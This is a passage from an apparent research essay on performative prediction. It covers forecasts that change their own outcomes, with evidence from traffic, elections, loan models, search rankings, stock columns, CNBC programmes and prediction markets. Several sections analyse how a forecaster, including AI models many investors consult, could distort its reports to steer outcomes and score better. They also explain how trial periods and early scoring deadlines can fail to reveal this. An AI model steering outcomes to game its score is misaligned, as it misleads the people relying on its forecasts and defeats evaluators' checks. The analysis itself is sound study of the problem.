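There is less evidence for traffic. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect roads to settle into a new pattern within hours after navigation systems start recommending different routes, but they did not measure this. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses the fraction of drivers in a sample who changed their route because of the predictions, which gives the size of the response but not its speed. A driver can take a different exit within seconds of seeing a forecast, but the other road fills up only as the diverted cars reach it. A forecast of congestion five minutes ahead may therefore be scored before most of the effect occurs, while a forecast for an hour ahead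 will probably be scored after it.

An election forecast can affect the vote only until the polls close. A forecast from October can have its whole effect on one day in November, so a half-life is the wrong way to describe its influence. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) measured how strongly forecasts affect the decision to vote. In the study, 1,171 people played five rounds of an online game, making 5,845 decisions in total. Players started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning that the experimenters had set at random.

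When the probability was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%), and at 40 points it fell by 6.9% (3.6% to 10.2%). The projected vote share had no detectable effect. A separate survey experiment with 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel suggests why. Respondents who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote. Those who saw the same polling information presented as a 55% vote share expected 56.5%.

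These results don't give a value of α for who wins. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between players whose team was ahead and those whose team was behind, and if both sides lose voters equally, the same candidate wins. The forecast changes the winner only if it discourages one side more. They think this may have happened in 2016, because the audience for such forecasts leaned left. Players in the game also decided immediately after seeing the numbers, so the results don't show how a forecast's effect builds or fades over weeks.

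Real elections offer some evidence that a few hours are enough to influence voters. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that found turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when they still voted after the release of mainland exit polls. They also report that telling people about close polls by telephone raised turnout among those reached, while postcards had no detectable effect, including in *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017). Nobody can check whether recipients read the postcards, and if they didn't, more time before the election would not have helped.

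Whether a forecast comes too late to affect the outcome also depends on which outcome is used to score it. On election night in 2018, a faulty live forecast from the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The forecast couldn't change votes already cast, but the odds of a Republican hold on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50% while the error lasted.

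Some responses to a prediction take months. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes an Ebola forecast from the summer of 2014 that projected up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened. The forecast later got credit for helping to trigger the international response that kept the number far lower. Governments and aid agencies need weeks to send staff and build clinics, so a forecast of cases one week ahead would have had almost no effect on its own outcome.

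### Populations that adapt gradually

The original theory of performative prediction treats the response as complete by the time anyone collects new data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop that assumption. Their main example is a bank that uses a predictive model to screen loan applicants, who gradually learn what the model rewards. If d is the current distribution of applicants and θ (theta) is the model in use, then the next distribution is

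$$d' = \mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),$$

where Tr is a "transition map". The setting is called *stateful* because the next distribution depends on the current state of the population as well as on the model.

In one of Brown and colleagues' special cases, each round mixes a fraction δ (delta) of the fully adapted distribution into the current one. If the bank keeps the same model for n rounds, the adapted share is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. This is the half-life curve in discrete steps, and with δ at 10% the half-life is about 6.6 rounds. If the response isn't too sensitive, the population eventually settles into a distribution that stays the same as long as the model does. Brown and colleagues judge a model by its *long-run loss*, its loss on that settled distribution.

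An early score covers a population that has only partly adapted to the model's predictions. If a model does well only by changing how people behave, that change raises its early score only a little, which is the safeguard that short deadlines are supposed to provide. For the same reason, a model that will do badly once people have adapted can still score well early on.

A second special case divides the population into groups that react at different speeds, the first to the current model, the second to the previous round's model, and so on. Brown and colleagues simulated three such groups, each a copy of 18,357 real credit records. When the bank retrained its model every round, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds.

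Fast groups like these can account for most of the influence that remains under a short deadline, even if they are small. In the half-life model, suppose that 90% of the eventual reaction has a half-life of one day and 10% has a half-life of five minutes. With a one-hour deadline, α is then 0.038, compared with 0.009 if the whole reaction had a half-life of one day, and the gap between report and truth is about 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.2. Four-fifths of the remaining influence comes from the fast tenth, which an average response time would not show.

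*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) generalizes the setting by letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of models, which allows for reactions that accelerate, as bank runs do. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes unrelated to the model, such as seasons or new policies. They find that when these outside changes dominate and are slow, regular retraining works no matter how strongly people react to the model. A forecast with a short deadline and an audience that reacts slowly is close to this case, and its main difficulty is keeping up with outside changes.

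### What happens after the deadline

An early deadline can make a myopic forecaster completely honest without reducing its influence on the world. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies a yes-or-no event with a linear response and a squared loss. When people adapt before scoring and α is positive, the best report has the same gap and saving as in the formulas used here. When scoring comes before people adapt, which the paper calls "rapid deployment", the best single report is the true probability.

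That honest report still affects the event's chance in the next round. Suppose the chance is temporarily 80%, its long-run level is 70%, and half of the difference would normally disappear by the next round. With α at 0.3, publishing 80% makes the next round's chance 76.5% instead of 75%. The forecaster has no incentive to cause this increase, since its score is already fixed, but the increase still matters to the people the event affects.

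A short deadline removes the incentive to influence the outcome only if the forecaster ignores later scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance without interference, α is 0.3, and the forecaster gives the second score 90% of the weight of the first. In the two-round version of the model that Tsoy and colleagues solve, the best first report is 75.9%, although the chance at the time of scoring is still 70%. This report adds 0.0035 to the first round's loss, but it also raises the second round's chance to 71.8%. That makes the second event more predictable and reduces its loss by 0.0074.

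Frequent updating can also make outcomes less stable when forecasts are self-defeating. In a version of the model with no final round, a forecaster predicts which of two roads will be less busy, and drivers crowd onto that road. The forecasts even out the traffic if drivers respond weakly, but if they respond strongly, the forecasts that minimize long-run loss alternate between extremes, and so does the traffic.

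In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) cite earlier work in noting that feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. Anyone who checks forecasts only against early outcomes will miss any effects that appear later.

Shortening the deadline usually changes the question as well as the forecast's influence. The table keeps the honest forecast at 70% in every row, but a bank with a 70% chance of failing within a week has only about a 0.7% chance of failing within the next hour, if the risk is spread evenly. With α at 0.009, as in the table's one-hour row, the best report is then about 0.3%. That error is only 0.4 percentage points and improves the forecaster's score by 0.00002, but a depositor who relied on the forecast would think the risk was less than half its actual size.

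## Why useful short-term forecasts tend to influence their outcomes

If a forecast resolves before any depositor can move money, it can't affect the bank. Depositors can't use it to protect their savings either. One might conclude that a short horizon makes a forecast harmless only by making it useless. The argument runs as follows:

1. A forecast is useful only if someone can act on it before the outcome.
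2. Anyone who acts before the outcome changes something before the outcome.
3. So a useful forecast, however short its horizon, can change its outcome.

Most people who want a forecast have a decision to make, although a forecast can also test a theory or the forecaster's skill, which doesn't require anyone to act in time. But a forecast can be useful for a decision without influencing the outcome it predicts, because people may change something else in response. A commuter who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella stays drier without affecting the rain.

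### Umbrellas and rain dances

The umbrella comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, who compare it with a rain dance. A policymaker who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is. Another, who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. If x is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the benefit of doing slightly more of x is

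$$\frac{d\pi}{dx} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x}.$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct value of the action, which depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The term after it is the value of the action's effect on the rain, which is zero for an umbrella. A rain dance has no direct value, so only its effect on the rain could justify it.

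The influence strength α depends on the same effect of x on Y. If Y is the probability of the event and readers choose x after seeing the forecast p, then

$$\alpha = \frac{dx}{dp}\times\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x}.$$

α can be zero because nobody responds to the forecast, in which case the forecast is useless, or because the response doesn't affect the outcome. For a rain forecast, α is zero even if everyone in the city acts on it.

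Many forecasts inform both decisions that prepare for an outcome and decisions that may change it. Kleinberg and colleagues mention predicting how long a worker will stay unemployed, to help her choose how much to save and how to look for a job. Saving more helps her get through a long spell without work, while a better search may shorten it.

Their main example also shows that influence can be strongest at the shortest horizons. Hip and knee replacements benefit only patients who live long enough to recover, so Kleinberg and colleagues predicted deaths among 98,090 Medicare patients who had the surgery. They counted only deaths from one to twelve months afterwards, because surgery itself can kill a patient in the first month and they wanted to predict mortality rather than measure the effect of operating. Starting the measurement window later removed influence that an earlier window would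 have included.

### Five short-term questions

Forecasting tomorrow's rain doesn't change how much rain falls. Fybish and Susnjak cite earlier work that found feedback loops less common in weather prediction than in fields such as product recommendation. But if the same weather information is used to forecast low attendance at tomorrow's outdoor concert, people who read that forecast may stay at home.

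A hospital's demand for beds is a harder case. Managers who expect a full hospital can call in more nurses, which helps them cope but doesn't free beds, or postpone planned operations, which does. Suppose they postpone two more operations for every ten points added to the forecast probability of running out of beds, and each postponement lowers the actual probability by 1.5 points. Then α is −0.3. As in the earlier example of a self-defeating forecast, the forecaster plays down a likely shortage, and it also exaggerates an unlikely one. If the honest forecast is 20%, the best report is about 26%, and the extra postponements lower the actual probability to 18%.

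Scoring the hospital's forecaster on emergency arrivals instead of occupied beds would reduce the problem, since managers can postpone planned operations but can't postpone emergencies. It might not remove the problem completely, because a predictive triage system may itself alter when patients arrive, as Fybish and Susnjak note.

An hour-ahead price forecast has few uses that don't affect the price. A trader who expects a rise can profit by buying now, and buying pushes the price up. A household that uses the forecast only to plan its budget doesn't have this effect, but it rarely needs to know the price an hour ahead.

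Whether a forecast of a power outage tonight affects the outage depends on who reads it. A household can buy candles, while a grid operator can start a reserve power station and prevent the outage. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a distinction that Grunberg and Modigliani drew between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can change events. That distinction holds if "private" means that nobody acts on the prediction. But a confidential forecast sent to one grid operator may affect the outage more than a public forecast that prompts a million households to buy candles.

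How much a short-term epidemic forecast influences its outcome depends largely on how long infections take to appear in the statistics. Many of the people who will test positive next week are already infected, so staying at home from today prevents relatively few of next week's cases. A hospital can still use the week to rearrange its staff. Short horizons suit cases like this, where people can adapt faster than they can change the outcome. However, if an alarming forecast sends more people to get tested, the number of recorded cases may change before the epidemic does.

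### When many people adapt at once

An action that only helps one person adapt to a forecast can change the outcome when thousands of people take it. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour are heading for a road that can carry 1,800, and a navigation service forecasts a jam. One driver who takes another route saves time but barely changes the jam. If 15% of the drivers do the same, 1,700 cars an hour remain and there is no jam. Each driver was only trying to get home, as in the concert example from Kehrenberg and colleagues.

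A forecast of a power outage can also influence whether the outage happens. If the cause is a shortage of power, a million households charging their batteries that afternoon to prepare will make the shortage worse. The charging makes no difference if the cause is a storm that brings down power lines. Whether a question is safe therefore depends on what would happen if the whole audience acted on the answer, and an estimate based on one typical reader can miss nearly all of the forecast's influence.

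According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would affect the economy it described, and that this made forecasting social events different from forecasting natural ones. He also recognized that a forecaster with a monopoly has more influence than one of several competitors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a navigation service whose traffic forecasts affect fewer drivers when a second service takes some of its users.

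### Who asks and who listens

People have more reason to pay for a forecast when the answer could change what they do, and they often have most to gain when they can still prevent or bring about the event. Kleinberg and colleagues list public decisions that better predictions would improve, including which defendants a judge should detain before trial, which places health inspectors should visit and which young people a social programme should help. They call these prediction problems because a good decision depends on knowing who or what is at risk. But the decision can also change the predicted outcome, since a detained defendant can't commit the predicted crime on the street and a restaurant may clean its kitchen after an inspection. Some customers do pay for forecasts of events they can't influence, as farmers and event organizers do with the weather. Even so, questions from paying customers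 probably have a higher average α than questions about the world in general.

A good record is a second source of influence. Suppose that α would be 0.5 if every reader believed the newspaper, and that α is proportional to the share who do. When the newspaper is new and 10% of readers believe it, α is 0.05. If the honest forecast is 70%, the best report is then about 71%, and it reduces the expected loss by only 0.0001. After years of accurate forecasts, 60% of readers believe the newspaper and α is 0.3, as in the first worked example, where the best report reduces the expected loss by 0.009. A sixfold increase in trust has therefore increased the gain from steering about eightyfold.

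A myopic forecaster wouldn't plan to gain influence next year by reporting honestly today. It would gain the influence anyway, and could then raise its score on each later question by distorting its answer. A trial period in which nobody acts on the forecasts would not reveal this, because α is zero throughout and honesty scores best.

The evidence that a better record raises influence is thin. Morgenstern's remark about authority supports the link, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner don't report measuring its size. More accurate predictions aren't always trusted more, either. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, describes work on people who oversee a model's predictions and can overrule them. If an update makes the model more accurate but its predictions clash with what they expect, they may stop trusting it and decide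 everything themselves, in which case α falls as accuracy rises.

If people judge forecasters only by whether the predicted events occurred, forecasters will tend to gain trust when their forecasts are self-fulfilling and lose it when they are self-defeating. For example, a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks like a false alarm afterwards, even though it was useful. Distorted reports can limit this effect by making the forecaster look overconfident, but they barely do so when α is close to 1.

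### Measuring how far a predictor can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of influence over a whole population. Let U be the set of people who use a service, and F the set of changes that the firm running it could make to its predictions. For each person u, z(u) describes that person's current behaviour and z_f(u) the behaviour that would follow change f. The firm's *performative power* is

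$$P = \sup_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{dist}\bigl(z(u),\,z_f(u)\bigr)\bigr].$$

For each possible change, the formula averages how far people's behaviour would move, and P is the largest of these averages (strictly, the supremum). Unlike α, which measures the response to a small change in a forecast, P measures how far the predictor could move people in total. An investigator can find a lower limit on P by testing a single change, without knowing what the firm wants or how its market works.

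Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering. They compare a firm that fits its model to existing data with one that also allows for the model's effect on people. The second firm's expected loss is lower by at most 4LP, where P is performative power and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as behaviour changes. This limit can be very loose. In the bank example with an honest forecast of 70% and α at 0.3, printing 0% changes the outcome most, lowering the chance of failure to 49%. P is therefore 0.21, and L is at most 1 for the quadratic loss, so the limit on the gain is 0.84, while the actual gain is 0.009. The theorem is more informative when P is zero, as with rain, because steering then gains nothing.

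In the paper's model of competing firms, two firms that offer interchangeable services can each end up with no performative power. But competing firms that coordinate can regain the power of a monopoly. Several newspapers that all print one agency's forecast would presumably have that power too.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment with real users of online search. A search ranking works somewhat like a forecast of what the user will find relevant, although it doesn't state a probability, and the user can click within seconds. The experiment was prompted by the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services and displaying its own prominently.

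Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote a browser extension that hid each search results page as it loaded, randomly assigned the search to one of several arrangements, and then showed the page. The delay, about 40 milliseconds, was too short for users to notice. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, others hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and the control left the page unchanged. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks during their ordinary searches. After data cleaning, which included dropping each participant's first four days, 45,625 clicks remained, 98.9% of them on Google.

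Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a relative loss of 44%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google shows a shopping box, adding advertisements and boxes and also moving the result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%, but these searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. A system that learned only from those clicks would tend to keep whichever of these rankings it started with. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original first choice received more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there.

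The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users. The Bing sample, about 600 searches, is too small to support firm conclusions. The experiment also can't separate trust in Google from the convenience of clicking the top result, so it doesn't test whether a good record increases influence. It does give strong evidence that an answer can have large effects within seconds when the person who sees it also produces the outcome.

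### Short-term questions that are safe by nature

Some useful short-term questions are safe even for a forecaster that would steer outcomes if it could, because readers can only adapt to the outcome, and it stays the same even if all of them do. Tomorrow's rainfall meets this condition, and next week's epidemic nearly does if the score depends on infections that have mostly already happened. Restricting a forecaster to such questions excludes the forecasts that people most want when they hope to prevent something. For example, it could tell a household to buy candles for tonight's blackout, but it couldn't warn the grid operator early enough to prevent the blackout.

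## Financial forecasts that move the prices they forecast

A share price is the price of the latest trade, so a forecast can change it as soon as one reader acts. Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that a company's shares, which closed at $100 yesterday, will rise this week. Readers who believe the column place orders to buy. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell shares throughout the day, raise the prices they quote, partly because they are running out of shares to sell and partly because the buyers may know something they don't. Other traders have no opinion about the company but expect the readers to buy, so they buy first and hope to sell to them at a higher price. The shares may already cost $103 by the time slower readers finish the article.

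The columnist has moved the price without trading.

### Information and attention

The price may rise because the columnist has noticed something that other investors missed. In that case the shares were too cheap at $100, and they should stay near the new price. Or the column may contain nothing new and only draw attention to the company. Investors choosing among thousands of shares are more likely to buy one they have just read about, and if enough of them do this at once, they push the price above what the company's prospects justify. The price should then fall back as the buying stops and better-informed traders sell.

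Economists therefore check whether the rise reverses. They calculate the *abnormal return*, the share's return minus the return expected from the market or similar shares over the same period. A lasting rise suggests that the price responded to information, a complete reversal suggests that it responded to attention, and a partial reversal suggests some of each. In *News and Asymmetric Information*, Tetlock applies similar reasoning to ordinary news, finding that price moves reverse less when there is news about a company, especially a small one, and inferring that each story about a small company contains more information.

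A reversal doesn't show whether the forecast caused the rise. A columnist may write about a company because of good news that morning, and the news would have raised the price anyway. Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues (2011), in *Journalists and the Stock Market*, avoided this problem by using the schedule of *Wall Street Journal* columnists. The schedule doesn't depend on the day's news, so a consistent link between a particular writer and the market's return probably comes from the writing. Taking account of who wrote the column let them explain about 35% more of the daily variation in the Dow Jones index than they could without it. The absolute increase may be small, because daily returns are so hard to explain.

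### The Dartboard column

In October 1988, the *Wall Street Journal* began something close to a controlled experiment in its monthly "Investment Dartboard" column. Four professional investors each picked a share, usually to buy, while four amateurs threw darts at a list of shares. The newspaper later compared the results, and the professionals whose picks did best came back for another round. Because the column named both kinds of pick, the dart picks show what happens when a share merely appears in it.

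Liang, Ramchander and Sharma (1995), in *The Performance of Stocks*, followed 120 professional picks and 120 dart picks from the column's first three years. The professionals' picks had an average abnormal return of 2.87% on the day of publication and 0.80% on the next. The dart picks did not move detectably on either day, so investors were responding to the professionals' endorsement. About a month later, the professionals' total gain had shrunk to 0.89%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

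Other studies of the column also found a jump in prices but attributed it to different causes. Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The "Dartboard" Column*, found an average abnormal return of 4% over two days, which partly reversed within 25 trading days, and trading at twice its normal volume. They concluded that both naive buying and real information had raised prices. Liang (1999), a different economist with the same surname, found in *Price Pressure* that the two-day effect reversed within 15 days and attributed it mainly to naive investors. People who followed the experts' advice had a risk-adjusted loss of 3.8% over six months. Liang also found that the jump was related to the experts' track records, as one would expect if a good record increases a forecaster's influence.

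Liang and colleagues reported a much larger six-month loss of 9.22%, but their method may exaggerate it. They predicted each share's return from its behaviour between about eighteen and six months before publication. If the professionals favoured shares that had done unusually well in that period, ordinary returns afterwards would count as losses.

### Two television programmes

A newspaper's readers react over a morning or longer, so daily prices can't show how fast any of them trade. Busse and Green (2002), in *Market efficiency in real time*, timed the reaction to two segments on CNBC, an American financial television channel, that reported analysts' views of individual shares while the market was open. They recorded 322 reports between June and October 2000, according to Alpha Architect's *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011). Prices began to move within seconds of the first mention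 and fully adjusted to positive reports within a minute, while the rate of trading doubled.

Viewers who traded within 15 seconds could still make a small profit on positive reports from the midday segment. Alpha Architect, an investment firm, reads the paper's chart as showing a gain of about 0.4%, before trading costs, for someone who bought at the moment of a positive mention and sold 25 seconds later. Negative reports seemed to take longer to have their full effect. These results show how fast an audience can react, but a fast reaction isn't evidence that the analysts lacked real information.

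*Mad Money*, another CNBC programme, offers evidence on both speed and reversal. In *Market Madness?*, Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009) identified 391 shares that its host, Jim Cramer, recommended buying for the first time between November 2005 and June 2006. The programme starts at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange has closed, so they compared each share's closing price that day with its opening price the next morning. The average overnight abnormal return was 3.38% among the 331 shares with suitable data. It was 6.69% for the smallest of five company-size groups and 0.67% for the largest.

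The timing suggests that the programme caused most of this. In after-hours trading, prices rose between 6 and 7 p.m., while the programme was on air, but not while Cramer was taping it earlier. About 34,000 more viewing households with incomes above $60,000 (one standard deviation) added more than 0.8 percentage points to the jump, while the number of low-income viewers made no detectable difference. The influence strength α therefore depends on how much money a forecast's readers can move, so the number of readers can be a poor guide to α.

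The gain shrank from over 3% two days after the programme to under 2% after nineteen trading days. When the recommendation was the only news about a company, the average gain fell from 3.8% overnight to 1.1% after 50 trading days. When there was other news around the same time, it rose from 2.0% after one day to 2.7% after 50. Attention therefore seems to explain most of the rise in share price for companies with no other news. In the journal version of the study, Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2012) also found that sell recommendations had only weak effects.

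Prices took weeks to correct even though some traders knew what was happening. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and trying to buy it back later at a lower price. On the day after a recommendation, short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 for every thousand shares the company had issued. But short selling was harder and more expensive than buying on Cramer's advice, because the cost of borrowing rose most for the shares that had jumped furthest, and a short seller loses money if the price rises again before it falls.

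Other corrections take less than a day. *Overnight Returns and Firm-Specific Investor Sentiment* (Aboody and colleagues, 2018) describes research by Berkman and colleagues on individual investors who place orders outside working hours for shares that have attracted attention. Their orders push up the next morning's opening price, and the rise reverses during that trading day. A forecaster who predicted the rise would get credit for it if scored at the opening price but not at the close.

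Interviews with chief executives on CNBC had an effect somewhere in between. In a study of 6,937 interviews from 1997 to 2006, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The CNBC Effect*, the abnormal return was 1.62% over the three trading days ending with the interview and −1.08% over the next ten. The interview can't have caused any rise in the two days before it. But according to CXO Advisory, both the rise and the reversal were larger when the audience was larger, which suggests that the broadcasts contributed.

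### Scoring a forecast before the price corrects

A forecast can push a share price too high, but an overpriced share eventually falls, so the forecaster's influence on the price builds up and then fades. A shorter deadline can therefore give forecasters more credit for a move they caused. In the earlier bank model, a longer deadline could only increase the forecaster's influence on the outcome or leave it unchanged, because a failed bank stays closed.

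Suppose a professional in the Dartboard column knows nothing useful about the companies and states the probability that each pick will beat the market. If nobody read the column, the honest answer would be about 50%. Now assume that publication causes the average abnormal returns that Liang and colleagues measured. Individual shares also vary a lot from day to day. The study's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 2.7% a day for each share, if shares move independently. If m is the average abnormal return in percent after n trading days, and the daily variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that a pick is ahead of the market is

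$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{2.7\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The last column below gives the expected quadratic loss for stating this probability accurately, q(1 − q).

| Trading days until scoring | Professionals' average return | Dart picks' average return | Chance that a professional's pick is ahead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87% | −0.34% | 86% | 0.12 |
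| 2 | 3.66% | −0.26% | 83% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 2.35% | 0.25% | 64% | 0.23 |
| 22 | 0.89% | 0.76% | 53% | 0.25 |
| 43 | −1.51% | 1.51% | 47% | 0.25 |

If the score depends on the first day's price, the professional can announce 86% and be right, because publishing the pick makes the forecast accurate. The professional's expected scoring loss is about half that of someone who admits to knowing nothing and says 50%. With a one-month deadline, this advantage almost disappears. If information caused part of the rise, as Barber and Loeffler concluded, the real professionals deserved some of the credit, but a one-day score can't show how much.

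The professional could do even better by choosing small companies, whatever their prospects. Cramer's largest companies rose by an average of 0.67% overnight, which gives a 60% chance of being ahead the next morning. His smallest companies rose by an average of 6.69%, which gives an 89% chance even if their prices vary twice as much from day to day.

A simple extension of the half-life model shows how many deadlines have this problem. Let τ_r be the half-life of the reaction and τ_c the half-life of the correction. The fraction of the maximum influence that remains at deadline h is

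$$\left(1-2^{-h/\tau_r}\right)2^{-h/\tau_c}.$$

Setting τ_r to ten seconds means that 98% of the reaction arrives within a minute, which is consistent with Busse and Green. Setting τ_c to ten trading days roughly matches how fast the Dartboard gain shrank between the second day and the twenty-second. Influence then peaks about two and a half minutes after publication, and more than a tenth of it is present at any deadline between 1.5 seconds and 33 trading days. Shortening the deadline from 21 trading days to one trading day raises the remaining influence from 23% to 93%.

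These half-lives come from different media and are only illustrative. Shares that Cramer recommended when there was no other news about them corrected more slowly. If they eventually lost the whole gain, its half-life was about 28 trading days, and more than a tenth of it would remain for about 90 trading days.

Waiting makes real skill harder to detect, because ordinary price movements accumulate. After 43 trading days, the standard deviation of a single share's return is about 18%. A forecaster whose picks beat the market by 3% through skill would need about 140 independent picks for that advantage to reach two standard errors. After one day, four picks would be enough, but the result would look the same if the forecaster's column had pushed the prices up by 3%.

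### When a forecast defeats itself

If everyone believes that a $100 share will cost $103 on Friday, they buy it today until it costs nearly $103. The forecast of Friday's price may still be accurate, since Grunberg and Modigliani showed that an accurate public price forecast can exist. But a forecast that the price will rise by 3% after today fails, because the rise has already happened. Similarly, a credible forecast of a crash on Friday can make shareholders sell today instead.

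The starting price can therefore determine whether a recommendation looks self-fulfilling or self-defeating. The shares Cramer recommended on *Mad Money* rose when measured from the close before the show. But viewers who bought on the first night had already pushed up the price for anyone who bought later. An investor who waited a day, bought the recommended shares that had no other news and held them for 50 trading days earned about 1.1 percentage points a month less than the shares' risk would predict.

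In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, law professor Levmore (2026) uses the term "predictor's dilemma" for the problem described earlier, in which a successful warning looks like a false alarm. If a teacher's warning makes one student study and pass a test, other students may ignore the next warning and fail. Levmore argues that this effect on reputation can lead even excellent forecasters to depart from predictions they know to be good, a motive that a myopic forecaster would not have.

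Levmore thinks that the market rarely responds to a single investment manager but does respond to well-known forecasters who have good records and invest their own money in line with their forecasts. The main example is Warren Buffett, who long headed the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Suppose he buys shares at $30 and his purchase raises the price to $33. Levmore thinks others may still have reason to follow him, even though he only judged the shares to be good value at $30, because he had many other companies to choose from and probably expected a long-run gain of more than 10%. If Buffett was wrong about the company, the price will fall when its earnings disappoint.

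In Levmore's account, self-defeating forecasts are easiest to see when they change how much money businesses have to invest. Trading existing shares may not change the businesses themselves. Suppose Buffett announces that private equity, which invests in companies that are not publicly traded, is risky and overvalued. His followers withdraw their money, and the value of private equity firms falls, as he predicted. But the firms can rank their investment opportunities, so they drop the worst ones when they have less money. Five equally large projects with expected returns of 14%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 6% have an average expected return of 10%. If a firm can afford only the best three, the average rises to 12%, and Buffett appears to have been wrong.

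This forecast would look self-fulfilling if it were scored early on the firms' market value, but self-defeating if it were scored years later on their returns. Whether it failed depends on what Buffett claimed. If he meant that returns would be poor as long as investors were competing to put so much money into the available projects, better returns after they withdrew money wouldn't prove him wrong.

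The example is hypothetical, and Levmore acknowledges that such arguments are hard to test. For instance, a successful industry also attracts less talented managers, which lowers returns for a different reason. Levmore expects self-defeating forecasts to disappear from markets eventually, because investors see the same pattern repeatedly and learn to trade ahead of it. The reversals after *Mad Money* suggest this learning can be slow. Cramer recommended stocks every weekday and short sellers responded, but viewers still bought at prices that later fell.

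### When many investors consult the same AI model

There is little direct evidence that AI forecasts move prices. The studies of the Dartboard column, CNBC and *Mad Money* cover newspaper and television forecasts from 1988 to 2006, and none measures what happens when many investors ask the same AI model for advice. They do suggest which conditions would affect whether that advice moves prices.

A forecast's effect on a price depends partly on how many people trade in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 investors independently decide whether to buy or sell a share, each with a 50% chance of buying. Most of their orders cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 100, the square root of 10,000. If 1,000 of them ask the same AI model and all follow its advice to buy, the imbalance is about 1,000. With a million investors, a tenth of whom follow the model, the imbalance is about 100,000,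 compared with about 1,000 if they all decided independently. A small fraction of investors following the same model can therefore dominate the order flow in a large market, provided they trade at about the same time.

Human forecasters can also make the same mistake together. Columbia Business School's *How Does News Coverage Affect World Finance* describes research in which an influential person who forecasts first pulls later forecasts in the same direction. If that person is wrong, the mistake is more likely to persist and make the group's average less accurate. People who use the same AI model could share a mistake without seeing each other's forecasts, and a thousand identical private answers can affect a price much as a published recommendation does.

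An AI model's share recommendations could move prices less than Cramer's did on television. His viewers heard a recommendation at 6 p.m. or in reruns at 9 p.m. and midnight, while a model's users can ask at any time and may get different answers. The jump after a *Mad Money* recommendation was also smaller when Cramer discussed more shares in the same episode, presumably because viewers spread their money among them. A model that recommends different shares to different users should also move each price less.

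The effect could distort comparisons between models even if neither has an incentive to steer its users. One user's order usually has almost no effect on the price, so a model that chooses each answer only for that answer's score has almost nothing to gain from influencing the user. But suppose two models are equally bad at choosing shares, and one has a million users who trade on its advice while the other has a thousand. If an evaluator compares each share's price just before the advice with its price the next day, the popular model will look better, because its users' purchases will have raised the prices of the shares it recommended. If the comparison attracts more users to that model, its next recommendations will raise prices even more.

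## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms where participants can affect the result

On a prediction market, a typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 25 cents suggests that traders put the chance of the event at roughly 25%. Anyone who buys at that price is betting that the true chance is higher, so a trade resembles a forecast scored in dollars. Some of these contracts depend on something one person can easily change, such as whether he attends a speech. By contrast, a single trader usually has to buy or sell a lot to move the share price of a large company.

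Prediction markets have grown quickly. Trading on the exchanges registered with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026). Those exchanges listed about 220 contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026.

A participant can change which bets win by causing or preventing the event, by altering the record that others use to judge it, or by influencing the ruling. Insider trading is different because the insider uses private knowledge without affecting the result. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier who took part in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. They allege that he used classified information to win more than $400,000 on the betting site Polymarket, as Offenhartz (2026) reports in *Kalshi reported former Rep. George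 Santos for allegedly placing a bet*. Such bets may be illegal, but they make the market price more accurate.

### Causing the event

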